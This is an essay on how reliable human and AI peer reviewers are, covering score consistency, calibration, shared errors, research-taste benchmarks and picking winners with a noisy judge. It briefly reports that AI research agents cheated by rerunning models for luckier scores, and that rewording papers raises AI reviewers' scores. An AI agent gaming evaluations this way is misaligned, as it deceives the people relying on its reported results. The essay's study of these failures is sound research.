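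Some of the forecasters' success may not have needed much expertise. Gordon and colleagues also found that the original studies' p-values, which measure how surprising a result would be if there were no effect, were related to whether the findings replicated, and a program can read p-values as easily as a person can. Yang, Youyou and Uzzi (2020), in *Estimating the deep replicability of scientific findings using human and artificial intelligence*, trained a model on the text of papers whose replication results were known. The model was right about 65% to 78% of the time on papers it had not seen. Its accuracy was comparable to that of the markets, though it was far simpler than today's language models.

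Replicating a study is less decisive than checking a factorisation. A second experiment can fail because it was too small or because the conditions had changed, and researchers have to choose what counts as success, such as a statistically significant effect in the same direction. But they can agree on that criterion in advance more easily than they can agree on a paper's quality, and anyone can then compare a forecast with the result.

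### Proofs that a computer can check

Computer-checked proofs come closest to removing judgment from reviewing. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). About 45% of the 722 came with proof code that a computer can check (Xena Project, *and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026).

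That is about 325 manuscripts. Readers of the other 400 or so have to check the argument themselves or trust someone who has, and a sign error in a long calculation is easy to miss. A proof assistant would reject a step that depended on the wrong sign, regardless of the proof's length or how many people had missed the error.

A person still has to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one described in the paper. A definition that is slightly too narrow can turn a difficult theorem into an easy one, and the proof assistant will accept a proof of the easy one. Checking the match takes much less work than refereeing the proof, because the reviewer needs to read only the definitions and the final statement, but it is easy to get wrong in an unfamiliar subject.

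OpenAI counted solutions or progress on 372 problems. A computer can confirm that a partial result follows from the axioms, but specialists have to decide whether it brings a full solution closer, and they may disagree.

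## AI systems as reviewers

AI systems already write a large share of peer reviews. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a text classifier labelled 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 as AI-generated. Some conferences now commission AI reviews openly. As with human reviewers, we can ask whether AI reviewers would give the same paper the same score again, whether they agree with other reviewers, and whether they are right. The first question is much easier to study with AI, because a model can review a paper ten times without remembering its earlier reviews.

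### The same paper, ten times

Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland had AI models each review 200 papers from ICLR 2025 and 2026 ten times, producing nearly 14,000 reviews. Voss (2026) reports in *56.5% Score Drift* that the most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for a little over 30%. Voss thinks this inconsistency fails the most basic requirement of a reliable evaluation.

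But giving the same score ten times in a row is a strict test of consistency. Suppose GPT-6 Sol only chose between two neighbouring scores for each paper. If it gave its usual score 94.5% of the time on every paper, all ten scores would match for about 56.5% of papers, and any two would match for about 90%. If it instead never changed its score on about 56.5% of papers and was equally likely to give either score on the rest, any two would match for about 78%. Its ten actual scores stayed within one point of each other for at least 91.5% of the papers. People are probably less consistent than this, judging by the simulated grant review in which reviewers scored the same proposals twice.

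Smaller and older models vary more. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, rate each of the 11,513 scored submissions to ICLR 2025 three times from its title and abstract. The reliability of a single rating was 0.417. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging ten ratings would raise that to 0.88, so more runs can remove most of the random variation.

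Removing the variation between a model's runs doesn't necessarily make its answers more accurate. *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026) repeated two assessment tasks ten times, with 100 samples each. On one task, a version of Llama gave exactly the same answers in all ten runs, and only 31% of them were correct. Across all the models, a majority vote over the ten runs raised accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points on average.

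A judge can also be consistent because it rejects nearly everything. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), two models graded AI agents' attempts at open research problems. GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5% of the submissions the same overall grade in all four runs, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. Part of the difference arose because Astra passed no submission on both of the first two stages, so its verdicts on later stages could hardly vary. Opus was slightly more consistent on individual checklist items, but a submission had to satisfy every item in a stage to pass it, so one changed answer could change the grade.

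### Steady scores on the wrong scale

If a model's scores are too high on average, averaging more of them gives a more precise wrong number. The expected squared error of an average of *n* runs is

offset² + (run-to-run variance) / n

Huang and Zhou also tested GPT-4o-mini on 232 papers chosen to cover the whole range of human scores. Its ratings were 2.13 points higher than the human averages on a ten-point scale. If separate runs typically varied by 0.6 points, averaging ten runs would reduce the typical error only from 2.21 points to 2.14. The model rated 97% of the papers between 6 and 8, so with a cut-off at 6 it rejected only 4.3% of the papers that human reviewers had scored below 6.

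Moving the cut-off fixes this problem but leaves the order of the papers unchanged. When Huang and Zhou adjusted the cut-off so that the model's scores led to the same share of all submissions being rejected as the human scores, kappa rose from 0.004 to 0.112. A single human reviewer, compared with the average of the others, had a kappa of 0.341.

Instructions have a similar effect. Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, had DeepSeek-V3.2 rate 7,083 submissions to ICLR 2024. Adding the conference's guidance for area chairs, which asks for selectivity, cut the average gap between the model's ratings and the human ratings from 1.46 points to 0.20. The rank correlation, which measures only how similarly the two sets of ratings order the papers, rose only from 0.377 to 0.387. Telling the model to lower its preliminary ratings and showing it past score patterns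 closed the gap almost completely but reduced the correlation to 0.321.

Without such corrections, models can disagree widely about how many papers to accept. Of the six AI reviewers in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), four rated between 80% and 99% of the same 150 papers "weak accept" or higher, while the other two rated only 7% to 17% that highly. For comparison, ICLR 2026 accepted 27.4% of its submissions.

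Successive versions of one model can differ just as much. For *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), Guo had twenty models review ICLR 2027 submissions in November 2026, using the official four-level scale, where 3 and 4 favour acceptance. In a sample of about two dozen papers, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, favoured accepting 82%. Opus 5.5, released in September, favoured 12%, and human reviewers favoured 31%. Running either version again changed the verdict on only one paper, so a repeatability test would not have revealed the change between versions. On 183 other submissions, drawn at random, the share favoured for acceptance was 52 percentage points lower with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 4.6.

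The two versions ranked papers much more similarly than this suggests. On another 57 papers, their rankings had a correlation of 0.73, although 25 papers moved from acceptance to rejection and none moved the other way. Telling the models to favour roughly the top 30% didn't bring either close to that share. Opus 5.5 stayed at 12% and Opus 4.6 rose to 92%.

Guo traced much of the drop to the written criticisms. When a third model rated both versions' critiques with the scores removed, the newer critiques still led to an acceptance rate 35 percentage points lower. They listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, versus 12 in the older ones, and the third model classed more than 80% of the weaknesses in both sets as supported by the paper's text. A long list of mostly valid complaints makes a paper look bad, even if nearly every paper would get a list of the same length. A conference that used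 a fixed cut-off on AI scores would therefore need to reset the cut-off whenever the developer replaced the model.

### Matching human scores

Most studies judge AI reviewers by how well their scores match those of human reviewers. The table gives correlations for ICLR papers and, where available, the correlation between one human reviewer and the others. All are rank correlations except the one for ICLR 2026.

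| Study | Model | Papers | Model and humans | One human and the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7,083 from ICLR 2024 | 0.38 | – |
| Huang and Zhou | GPT-4o-mini | 11,513 from ICLR 2025 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Baumann and colleagues | GPT-5.1 and Claude | 60 from ICLR 2026 | 0.15 | – |
| Guo | GPT-6 Astra | 119 from ICLR 2027 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Guo | Claude Opus 5.5 | 99 from ICLR 2027 | 0.44 | 0.23 |

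Part of the improvement from 2025 to 2027 comes from better models that read the paper and not just the abstract. But the human figures also changed, because the 2025 comparison uses reviewers' final scores and the 2027 one uses their first scores. First scores are the fairer comparison, because a model given only the paper lacks the discussion that shapes final scores.

The average human score is noisy, which limits how closely any other score can correlate with it. As with citations, the ceiling on that correlation is the square root of the average's reliability. Huang and Zhou estimate this ceiling at 0.815 for ICLR 2025, where papers had about four scores each. Guo compared the models with the average of only two first scores, so the ceiling was much lower. Across 36,464 papers, one reviewer's score had a correlation of 0.20 with the average of the other two. That implies a reliability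 of about 0.15 for a single review and a ceiling of about 0.5 for the two-score average, even for a judge who knew exactly what reviewers as a group would think.

Opus 5.5's result of 0.44 may therefore be close to the best possible. It also did better than a single human reviewer on the same papers, although the 95% interval for its advantage runs from just below zero to 0.42. A model can beat one reviewer without being a better judge of research, because a single reviewer's score includes personal opinion, which a model that predicts the usual view leaves out.

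Even a model that reached the ceiling could misjudge papers, because it would have learned the reviewers' shared mistakes as well as their insights. Suppose a model's scores correlate at 0.8 with reviewers' shared judgment, and that judgment correlates at 0.5 with true quality. By the formula used earlier for citations, the model's correlation with true quality could then be anywhere from −0.12 to 0.92.

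Predicting a conference's decisions is also an unfair test for comparing human and AI reviews. Baumann and colleagues measured how well ratings from human and AI reviews at ICLR 2026 separated accepted papers from rejected ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The human ratings scored 0.82 and the AI ratings 0.71. But area chairs had read the human ratings when they made the decisions, so the human score partly reflects the ratings' influence on those decisions.

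*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) has the same difficulty. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 rated 300 papers from that conference. All three gave accepted papers higher ratings than rejected ones, but unlike the human reviewers, none rated orals higher than posters. A second human committee might not have made that distinction either, since the NeurIPS 2021 committees had only three orals and spotlights in common.

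Another weakness of tests on past papers is that a model may have learned the papers' outcomes in training. When Guo gave Opus 5.5 the titles of ICLR 2026 papers, it named the right first author in all 27 cases where it gave a name. Opus 4.6 favoured all 11 of the past papers that it marked as recognised, when about five would have been expected. To avoid this problem, Guo registered predictions for the ICLR 2027 decisions, which are due on 16 December 2026.

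Later citations offer a test that doesn't depend directly on reviewers' opinions. Huang and Zhou found that human scores generally tracked citations better than GPT-4o-mini's did. But when the model rated papers in groups of five, its scores still predicted citations after controlling for the human scores, so they contained some information that the human scores lacked. *PaperScorer* (2026) describes a model trained on acceptance decisions. For 678 papers from ICLR 2025, the correlation between its predictions and citations was about 0.25, roughly the same as for the human scores.

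Current models don't reliably pick out award-winning papers. Guo also had them review papers that won awards at major conferences, leaving out any that a model recognised. GPT-6 Astra gave 18 of 20 a rating of 1 or 2, and its median estimate put them at the 59th percentile of submissions, compared with the 58th for ordinary ICLR papers. Gemini 4 Argon distinguished the two groups better, with median estimates at the 77th percentile for the award winners and the 58th for the ordinary papers. Awards are committee judgments too, so a low score for a prizewinner is not necessarily a mistake.

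### Are AI reviews more useful?

An AI review can help authors even if its score is useless. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared reviews from Claude Opus 4.8 with 134 human reviews of 124 papers. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts well to comment on drafts before journal submission. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality.

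The main judge was another AI model, GPT-5.5. It compared each pair of reviews in both orders, and a review won only if the judge chose it both times. King and Worthington show that the AI review ranked higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, both overall and in each area, such as methods or framing. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that giving the judge the paper as well made little difference, and that the AI review won at least 132 of the 134 comparisons.

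Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that three former journal editors also judged ten of the pairs without knowing that AI had written one review in each. The editors preferred the AI-written one 26 times out of 30. The human reviews contained roughly three times as many incorrect claims as the AI reviews, which cited no fabricated sources.

An AI judge could favour AI reviews for reasons unrelated to their usefulness. King and Worthington used a judge from a different company than the AI reviewer, and the result held when they rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style or compared only reviews of similar length. But the two models may still favour the same kinds of criticism. The editors' preference is therefore better evidence, although it covers only ten papers.

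In *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, the sociologist Hendrik Erz (2026) lists other objections: almost all of the papers were quantitative, an AI model had produced the categories for comparing reviews, and the editors may not have been experts on the papers' subjects. The last point matters most for accuracy, since a confident but mistaken criticism is hard to spot outside one's own field. In the study described earlier, the 45 scientists who rated criticisms of Nature papers did know the fields, and they called the best human reviewers' criticisms correct more often than those of any AI system. But that study tested older models, and its human reviewers and papers were different too.

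Direct comparisons of human and AI reviews at journals also conflict. King and Worthington cite two studies. In one, of 119 articles at BMJ Open, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In the other, two editors rated reviews of 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal without knowing which ones came from AI. On five of seven criteria, they gave higher ratings to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini than to the human reviewers.

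The human reviewers in the Harvard study were asked to help authors improve a draft, not to say whether a journal should publish it. Turner accepts the result for improving drafts but thinks an accountable person should still decide whether a paper is important enough for a journal. King and Worthington did not measure whether papers improved when revised in response to the AI reviews.

### Trials at conferences

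The largest deployment so far was at the 2026 AAAI conference, where the organisers added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews for each of the 22,977 papers sent for full review. In a survey summarised by Baumann and colleagues, participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors and raising points they had not considered. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues and to contain technical errors. Because every paper got an AI review, there was no comparison group for testing whether the reviews changed any decisions.

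The machine-learning conference ICML 2026 compared two rules on AI use in reviewing. Among papers whose authors would accept either rule, the organisers randomly moved 1,686 to reviewers who could not use AI at all and left 15,191 under the more permissive rule. Dudík reports acceptance rates of 27.0% and 26.5%, respectively, and average scores of 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews under the permissive rule were about 7% longer.

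But the permissive rule allowed reviewers to use AI only for understanding papers and polishing their own text, not for judging the work. Many reviewers also broke the rules. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used AI anyway, and 36.5% of those under the permissive rule reported at least one prohibited use.

In the trial, a text classifier labelled about 59% of the reviews of the papers moved to the ban as human-written, compared with 37% for the others. If the rule affected scores only through that difference of 22 percentage points, the results make it unlikely that replacing a human-written review with one containing AI text raises the score by more than about a quarter of a point on average. Even with equal averages, AI could have changed individual decisions by raising some papers' scores and lowering others'.

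Area chairs rated reviews slightly higher under the permissive rule, but adjusting for review length removed about half of the difference. Dudík cites an earlier experiment at NeurIPS in which evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that the researchers had lengthened without adding useful information. Human ratings of reviews therefore need some of the same checks as ratings by an AI judge.

NeurIPS designed its 2026 trial to test more direct help. Volunteers review each paper without AI, with an AI chat that has little guidance, or with a more structured one that guides them through the review. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which kind they are reading. The trial can show whether AI help makes reviews seem better to area chairs, but someone would have to check the criticisms against the papers to find out whether it makes them more accurate.

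### When every reviewer makes the same mistake

A shared error is a mistake that several judges make together. If each judge's errors have variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of *c*, the error in the average of *k* judges has variance

σ² × (c + (1 − c)/k)

Adding judges reduces the second part but not the first. A panel of *k* such judges is equivalent to *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*) judges with independent errors. With a correlation of 0.3, eight judges are equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, and a hundred to about 3.3. The Spearman-Brown calculations assume that *c* is 0, in which case the formula gives *k*.

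Running one model many times is an extreme case, because the runs differ only by random variation. Guo found that two runs of the same version of Claude Opus ranked papers with a correlation of 0.87 or 0.94, depending on the version. If two conferences each used such a ranking to accept the top quarter of papers, each would reject about 26% or 18% of the papers the other accepted, compared with half at NeurIPS. The AI committees would look much more consistent than the human ones even if their judgments were worse.

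Using different models helps less than one might hope. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports that Yuxiang Wei and colleagues tested eight models from different families on 1,404 conference submissions. The panel's ratings agreed with independent human ratings about as well as those of 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. Together, the eight reviews of each paper still missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had identified. When the models were given one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but not closer to the human ratings. Similarly, in the earlier experiments, members of each NIH panel came to agree with one another, but the panels did not agree with each other.

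Wei and colleagues also had nine AI models decide whether to accept each paper. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of the papers when they used AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they used human reviews. The conference may have been wrong about some of these papers, but a unanimous vote by the models does not prove that their decision is right.

Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. If those human scores were averages of about four reviews, they had a correlation of about 0.7 with the human reviewers' shared judgment, so each AI reviewer had a correlation of roughly 0.15 / 0.7, or 0.21, with that judgment. If the AI reviewers had nothing else in common, their scores would have a correlation of only 0.21², or about 0.05, with one another. These estimates are rough because they come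 from 60 papers, but the difference between 0.05 and 0.49 is large. The rest of the agreement could come from a common mistake or from something true about the papers that people overlooked, and we can't tell which from the scores.

AI reviews also resemble one another in content. Baumann and colleagues measured how similar reviews of the same paper were, on a scale where 1 means identical, and got 0.88 for AI reviews and 0.81 for human ones. This measure mixes wording with content, so *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) used AI models to list the problems raised in each review and match them across reviews of the same paper. The overlap between two reviews is the number of problems they share, divided by the number in the shorter list.

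At ICLR, the average overlap between two reviews of the same paper rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027. In 2026, a third review raised an average of 6.12 problems that the first two had not, but in 2027 it raised only 5.46. Across both years, pairs of reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written or AI-edited overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than unflagged pairs for the same paper. Similar phrasing can explain little of this difference, because when Gusev used AI to rewrite old human reviews without changing their substance, overlap rose by less than one percentage point.

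The detector misses some AI use and also flags reviews that people only polished with AI, so Gusev's results don't show how much of the increase AI caused. Overlap between unflagged reviews rose too, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Still, overlap would be expected to rise if more reviewers were asking similar models for help. *Fighting Fire with Fire* warns journal editors that when several reviewers privately rely on similar models, their errors become correlated. An editor might then reasonably count the same objection from three reviewers as three independent opinions, although it is closer to one.

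### Writing style

AI reviewers may share a preference for certain kinds of writing. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that they favoured the style of AI-written text and were biased against critical statements. The second bias could penalise authors for being frank about a method's problems, which human reviewers are supposed to encourage them to do.

Qin and colleagues found that, relative to human scores, AI scores tended to be higher for papers with long titles and lower for papers with many formulas. Both patterns appeared in all four models they tested, each from a different developer. They adjusted for subject area, author characteristics and a prediction of human ratings based on the paper's text, but papers with more formulas may still differ in substance from those with fewer.

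Experiments that change only a paper's presentation give clearer evidence. Baumann and colleagues found that authors can raise their scores from AI reviewers by rewording a paper without improving the research. Averaging the scores of several AI reviewers would not remove this advantage if the new wording raised every score.

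## Choosing research directions with a noisy judge

A reviewer of a proposal has to guess what the experiments will find, while a reviewer of a finished paper can check whether the experiments support its claims. Researchers and funders have to make the same kind of guess whenever they decide what to work on or fund next. They usually choose from many candidates, and picking the one that looks best makes a judge's errors matter more.

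### Ideas before and after the experiments

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, collected ideas from 49 researchers in natural language processing and from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from rated the AI ideas as more novel, with an average of 5.64 out of 10, compared with 4.84 for the human ideas. Overall scores hardly differed, at 4.85 for the AI ideas and 4.68 for the human ones. The human ideas were probably not the researchers' best, since 37 of the 49 thought of theirs on the spot.

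The reviewers agreed with one another only slightly more often than they would have by chance. Si, Yang and Hashimoto randomly split each idea's reviewers into two groups, took the top and bottom quarters of the ideas by one group's scores, and checked whether the other group agreed. The two groups agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same measure gives 66.0% for papers in the NeurIPS 2021 experiment and 71.9% for papers on language models at ICLR 2024. Each idea had only two to four reviewers, which may explain part of the gap.

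Reviewers' overall scores correlated at 0.85 with how exciting they found an idea, but at only 0.10 with how feasible they found it. An exciting idea may still fail, so in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, the same team (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested what happened when people carried the ideas out. The team randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each, 24 from the AI system and 19 from people. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and then wrote a short paper. Another group of reviewers, who again did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the papers.

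| Average score (out of 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell much further than the human ideas' scores, by more than chance can easily explain. The AI ideas ended up with lower scores on all four measures, but there were so few projects that this final difference could be luck. Their novelty score fell by a point, although an idea is no less new because it failed. Reviewers may have let disappointing results affect their other scores, as reviewers did in the simulated grant review described earlier.

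Before the experiments, reviewers often had to assume that a method would work. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but might not make a paper at all if they failed. Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that the earlier reviewers had mostly overlooked.

Some AI ideas also included work that was impractical to carry out. Reviewers liked one idea partly because it proposed a study with native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried out the idea used an AI judge instead, to save time and money, and a reviewer then criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers dropped a planned human evaluation from six AI ideas in this way, but excluding those ideas did not change the overall result.

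The early scores barely predicted the later ones. For overall quality, the correlation was −0.09 among AI ideas and 0.16 among human ideas. Combining the two gives about 0.02, although with 43 projects the true value could be from about −0.3 to 0.3. The later scores were reviewers' opinions too, so even someone who knew how the experiments would turn out could not have predicted them perfectly.

### The TASTE benchmark

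Baig and colleagues built TASTE to test how well AI models choose between proposals in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing harm. Nobody knows which proposals would have led to the best research, so a model's answer counts as correct if it matches an experienced researcher's preference.

They started from 93 proposals that researchers had written for a fellowship programme, and had Claude Opus 4.6 infer questions that might have prompted them. After adding some questions of their own and filtering, they had 45. The model wrote 80 proposals for each question, and several rounds of mostly automated selection reduced these to three.

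Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Four of them assessed the proposals for each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

When two researchers from different discussion pairs each stated a preference between the same two proposals, they agreed 53% of the time before discussion and 49% afterwards. The selection rounds had probably left proposals of similar quality, which makes agreement harder. But preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion matched those of outsiders 68% of the time. Discussion did not increase agreement overall, but it may have helped researchers recognise which of their preferences other people would share. This is based on only 58 comparisons.

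For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. To get more pairs, they also paired proposals written for different questions. This gave 166 pairs, which they cut to 92 by allowing each proposal to appear at most ten times. One researcher supplied the correct answers for 38 of the 92.

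Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would get 77% on these pairs. For many of the pairs, no outside researcher had scored both proposals, so the estimate combines different people's scores for the two proposals. When they used only outsiders who had scored both, they got 83%, but they could do this for just 50 pairs.

The nineteen AI models they tested scored between 41% and 60%, with an average of about 52%. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, but the best of nineteen models guessing independently would also be expected to score about 60% on 92 pairs. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer, which is some evidence that it was doing more than guessing. All nineteen models date from July 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

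The models shared some faults. They were instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but this decided their choice in about 42% of cases where both proposals answered the same question. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on those pairs by an average of 17 percentage points, though there were only 18 such pairs.

Models also seemed to leave useful information about novelty out of their overall preferences. When Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel, the answers had correlations of 0.36 to 0.51 with the researchers' preferences. But those answers had almost no positive correlation with the models' own overall preferences, which followed the models' answers about importance much more closely.

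### What a benchmark loses by keeping the clear cases

The 77% figure applies to an unusually easy set of choices. Baig and colleagues could make 285 comparisons of researchers' revised preferences among proposals for the same question. Only 58 started from a strongly confident preference, and only 18 of those also had a gap of two points. Someone choosing between several good proposals will mostly face the kind of choice that this filter removed, so a model could match the researchers on TASTE and still be no help with those choices.

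Filtering also removes different kinds of disagreement together. Baig and colleagues used an AI model to classify 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions. In 17% of them, somebody had misread the proposal, and leaving those cases out loses little. But another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. An experiment could answer those questions, and not knowing the answer is often the reason to run one. A further 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently, so there may have been no single correct preference.

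Errors that researchers share can survive the filter. If all the researchers underrate unfamiliar proposals, as the evaluators of the medical proposals may have done, they will confidently agree that an unfamiliar proposal is worse. The benchmark will count this mistake as the correct answer, and a model that picked the better proposal would lose marks.

The benchmark is still useful, because a model that can't match researchers even when they strongly agree is unlikely to be a good substitute for their feedback. But a high score would show only that the model had learned what researchers tend to agree on.

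### When the experiment returns a score

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring results. It sets eight open-ended AI research tasks, each with a numerical score for success. The model under test decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while a separate AI agent writes the code. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one high-end AI chip, and the final score comes from test data that the model under test never sees.

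Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent. They measured how much computing time a model needed to match the best human attempt on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this baseline, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

Claude Opus 5, an older model, scored 51% on TASTE, which is no better than guessing. On four of the *TasteVal* tasks, it was 1.12 times as efficient as the best human attempts. The tests measure different skills, but having a clear measure of success on those four tasks probably also contributed to the difference. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule, the model's efficiency fell to 0.54 times that of the best human attempts. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the human experts had the rule when they did the tasks.

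Measured results are noisy too, and the best human researchers handled this noise more carefully than Claude Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment. The researchers repeated their first experiment to see how much the score varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation.

*TasteVal* gives the researcher a problem, so it does not test the choice of problem. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) came closer to testing that choice. It gave six AI models seven recent papers and asked them to propose five small follow-up experiments at a time. The models ranked their proposals, and separate AI agents then attempted all 415. AI auditors valued the model's first choice most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random choice.

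The experiment a model had written down first did about as well, so this result may not reflect skill at choosing. First choices also passed the test that the model had set for them in advance more often than last choices did (47% against 29%), so the models may have ranked experiments partly by how likely they were to succeed. Kanke had no human judgments to compare with, so the auditors could have shared the models' preferences.

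### Picking the best of a hundred

Suppose someone uses a noisy judge to choose from many proposals whose true values follow a bell curve, with value and score both measured in standard deviations from the average. If the judge's scores have a correlation of *c* with true value, a proposal that scores *s* has an expected value of *c* × *s*. If *c* is 0.5, for example, a proposal that scores two standard deviations above average is expected to be only one above average in value.

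The highest of *N* random draws from a bell curve has an expected size, *m*, that grows slowly with *N*. It is about 1.54 for ten draws, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. The proposal with the highest score therefore has an expected value of

*c* × *m*

With 100 candidates, a perfect judge would choose one worth 2.51 on average, compared with 0 for a judge who guessed. If the correlation were 0.29, the rough estimate for NeurIPS scores and later citations, the judge's choice would be worth about 0.73 on average, which is better than roughly three quarters of the candidates.

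Averaging more reviews improves the choice. Suppose for now that reviewers make only individual errors, so the judgment they share is correct. With the single-review reliability of 0.26 estimated for NeurIPS, *c* is 0.51 for one review and 0.76 for the average of four independent reviews. The winner is then worth 1.28 with one review and 1.92 with four.

A funder that can pay for 400 reviews gets a winner worth about 1.51 by reviewing 400 proposals once each, 1.92 by reviewing 100 proposals four times each, and 1.93 by reviewing 50 proposals eight times each. Past a certain point, getting more reviews of each proposal is better than considering more proposals, even if extra proposals cost nothing.

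Extra proposals also help only if they differ from one another. The system in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* generated 4,000 ideas on a topic, but all except about 200 were near-duplicates. If the quality of ideas is normally distributed, a perfect judge choosing from 4,000 independent ideas would expect to find one about 3.62 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.75 when choosing from 200.

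The winning proposal's score also exaggerates the proposal's value, because a proposal is more likely to win if its reviewers happened to overrate it. If each of 100 proposals gets one review, the winning score will be about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. A second reviewer would on average score the same proposal only 0.65 standard deviations above the mean, or 26% of the original lead.

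People can exploit a judge's noise by having the same work judged repeatedly and keeping the best score. The best of ten scores for one piece of work will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations of the judge's random error above the work's average score. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) reports 39 detected cases of cheating by AI research agents. In 26 of them, the agent had run the same model again to try for a luckier score.

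### When the judges share an error

The calculation so far assumes that reviewers' shared judgment is correct. Suppose it has a correlation of only 0.5 with true value, because reviewers all overrate some things and underrate others. The correlation between their average score and true value is then half what it was before. The table shows the expected value of the winner among 100 candidates.

| Reviews per proposal | No shared error | With shared error |
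|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 1.92 | 0.96 |
| 26 | 2.38 | 1.19 |
| 100 | 2.47 | 1.24 |
| Unlimited | 2.51 | 1.25 |

With the shared error, the winner's expected value cannot exceed 1.25, however many reviewers there are. Even an unlimited number of reviewers would do slightly worse than one reviewer whose errors were all individual. Panels of AI reviewers are especially likely to have this problem, since their scores agree with one another much more than with human scores.

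Because of the shared error, the winning proposal also stands out more, on average, for qualities that reviewers overrate than for its value. With four reviews each, the winner is expected to be 0.96 standard deviations above average in value and 1.66 above average in the overrated qualities. With 1,000 candidates, these figures rise to 1.24 and 2.14, so the larger search raises the winner's expected value somewhat but raises the overrated qualities more.

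This may help explain why the AI ideas did so badly once people carried them out. The system generated thousands of ideas and used an AI ranker to choose among them, so it may have selected ideas that looked good as written proposals. If the same features impressed human reviewers, they would have overrated those ideas too. Si and colleagues did not test this explanation.

A larger search can even lead to a worse choice when the overrated feature is rare and has a strong effect. Suppose that one proposal in 1,000 contains a phrase that adds five standard deviations to its average score but nothing to its value, and that each proposal gets four reviews that share no other error. Among 100 candidates, the phrase will usually not appear, and the winner is worth about 1.7 on average. Among 5,000, about five proposals will contain it, and one of them will nearly always win. The winner's expected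 value falls to about 0.85 because the search is effectively a choice among those five.

### Training on review scores

A developer can also use a judge's scores to train a model by reinforcement learning. The model writes many proposals, the judge scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind that scored well. Over thousands of examples, this process becomes a search for high scores, and what the model learns depends on whether the judge's errors are random.

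Consider a judge that only accepts or rejects. Suppose it wrongly rejects a share *b* of good proposals and wrongly accepts a share *a* of bad ones, completely at random. A good proposal then has a 1 − *b* chance of acceptance, and a bad one has a chance of *a*. On average, writing a good proposal instead of a bad one increases the reward by

1 − *a* − *b*

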